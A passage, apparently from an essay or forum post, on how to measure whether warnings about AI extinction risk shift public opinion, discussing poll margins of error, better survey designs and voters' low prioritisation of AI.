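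Even a good pair of polls could miss a large effect. Pew's margin of error is 1.8 percentage points, or more than four million American adults, so a warning could change a million people's minds without a detectable change in the results. A warning could also matter by reaching a few powerful people. With Abramovitch's weight of a billion, one minute of the president's attention would count for more than all the minutes in the first estimate of Miles's audience, even if those minutes were given a weight of 12.

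A better study would survey the same people before and after a warning and ask whether they had seen it. Worried people may be more likely to come across warnings, so an even better study would show the warning to a random half of the participants and survey everyone again a month later.

People may also believe a warning and do nothing. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it would probably cause human extinction but did not name it. An earlier poll on extinction came up in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* on the EA Forum, where one commenter warned that people asked about an unfamiliar idea give answers that don't affect how they vote. Another replied that most people's beliefs about most subjects are no firmer, and that the answers at least show how the public might react if AI became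 a pressing issue. Repeating Jain's two questions now would help show whether September's warnings made AI a pressing issue.
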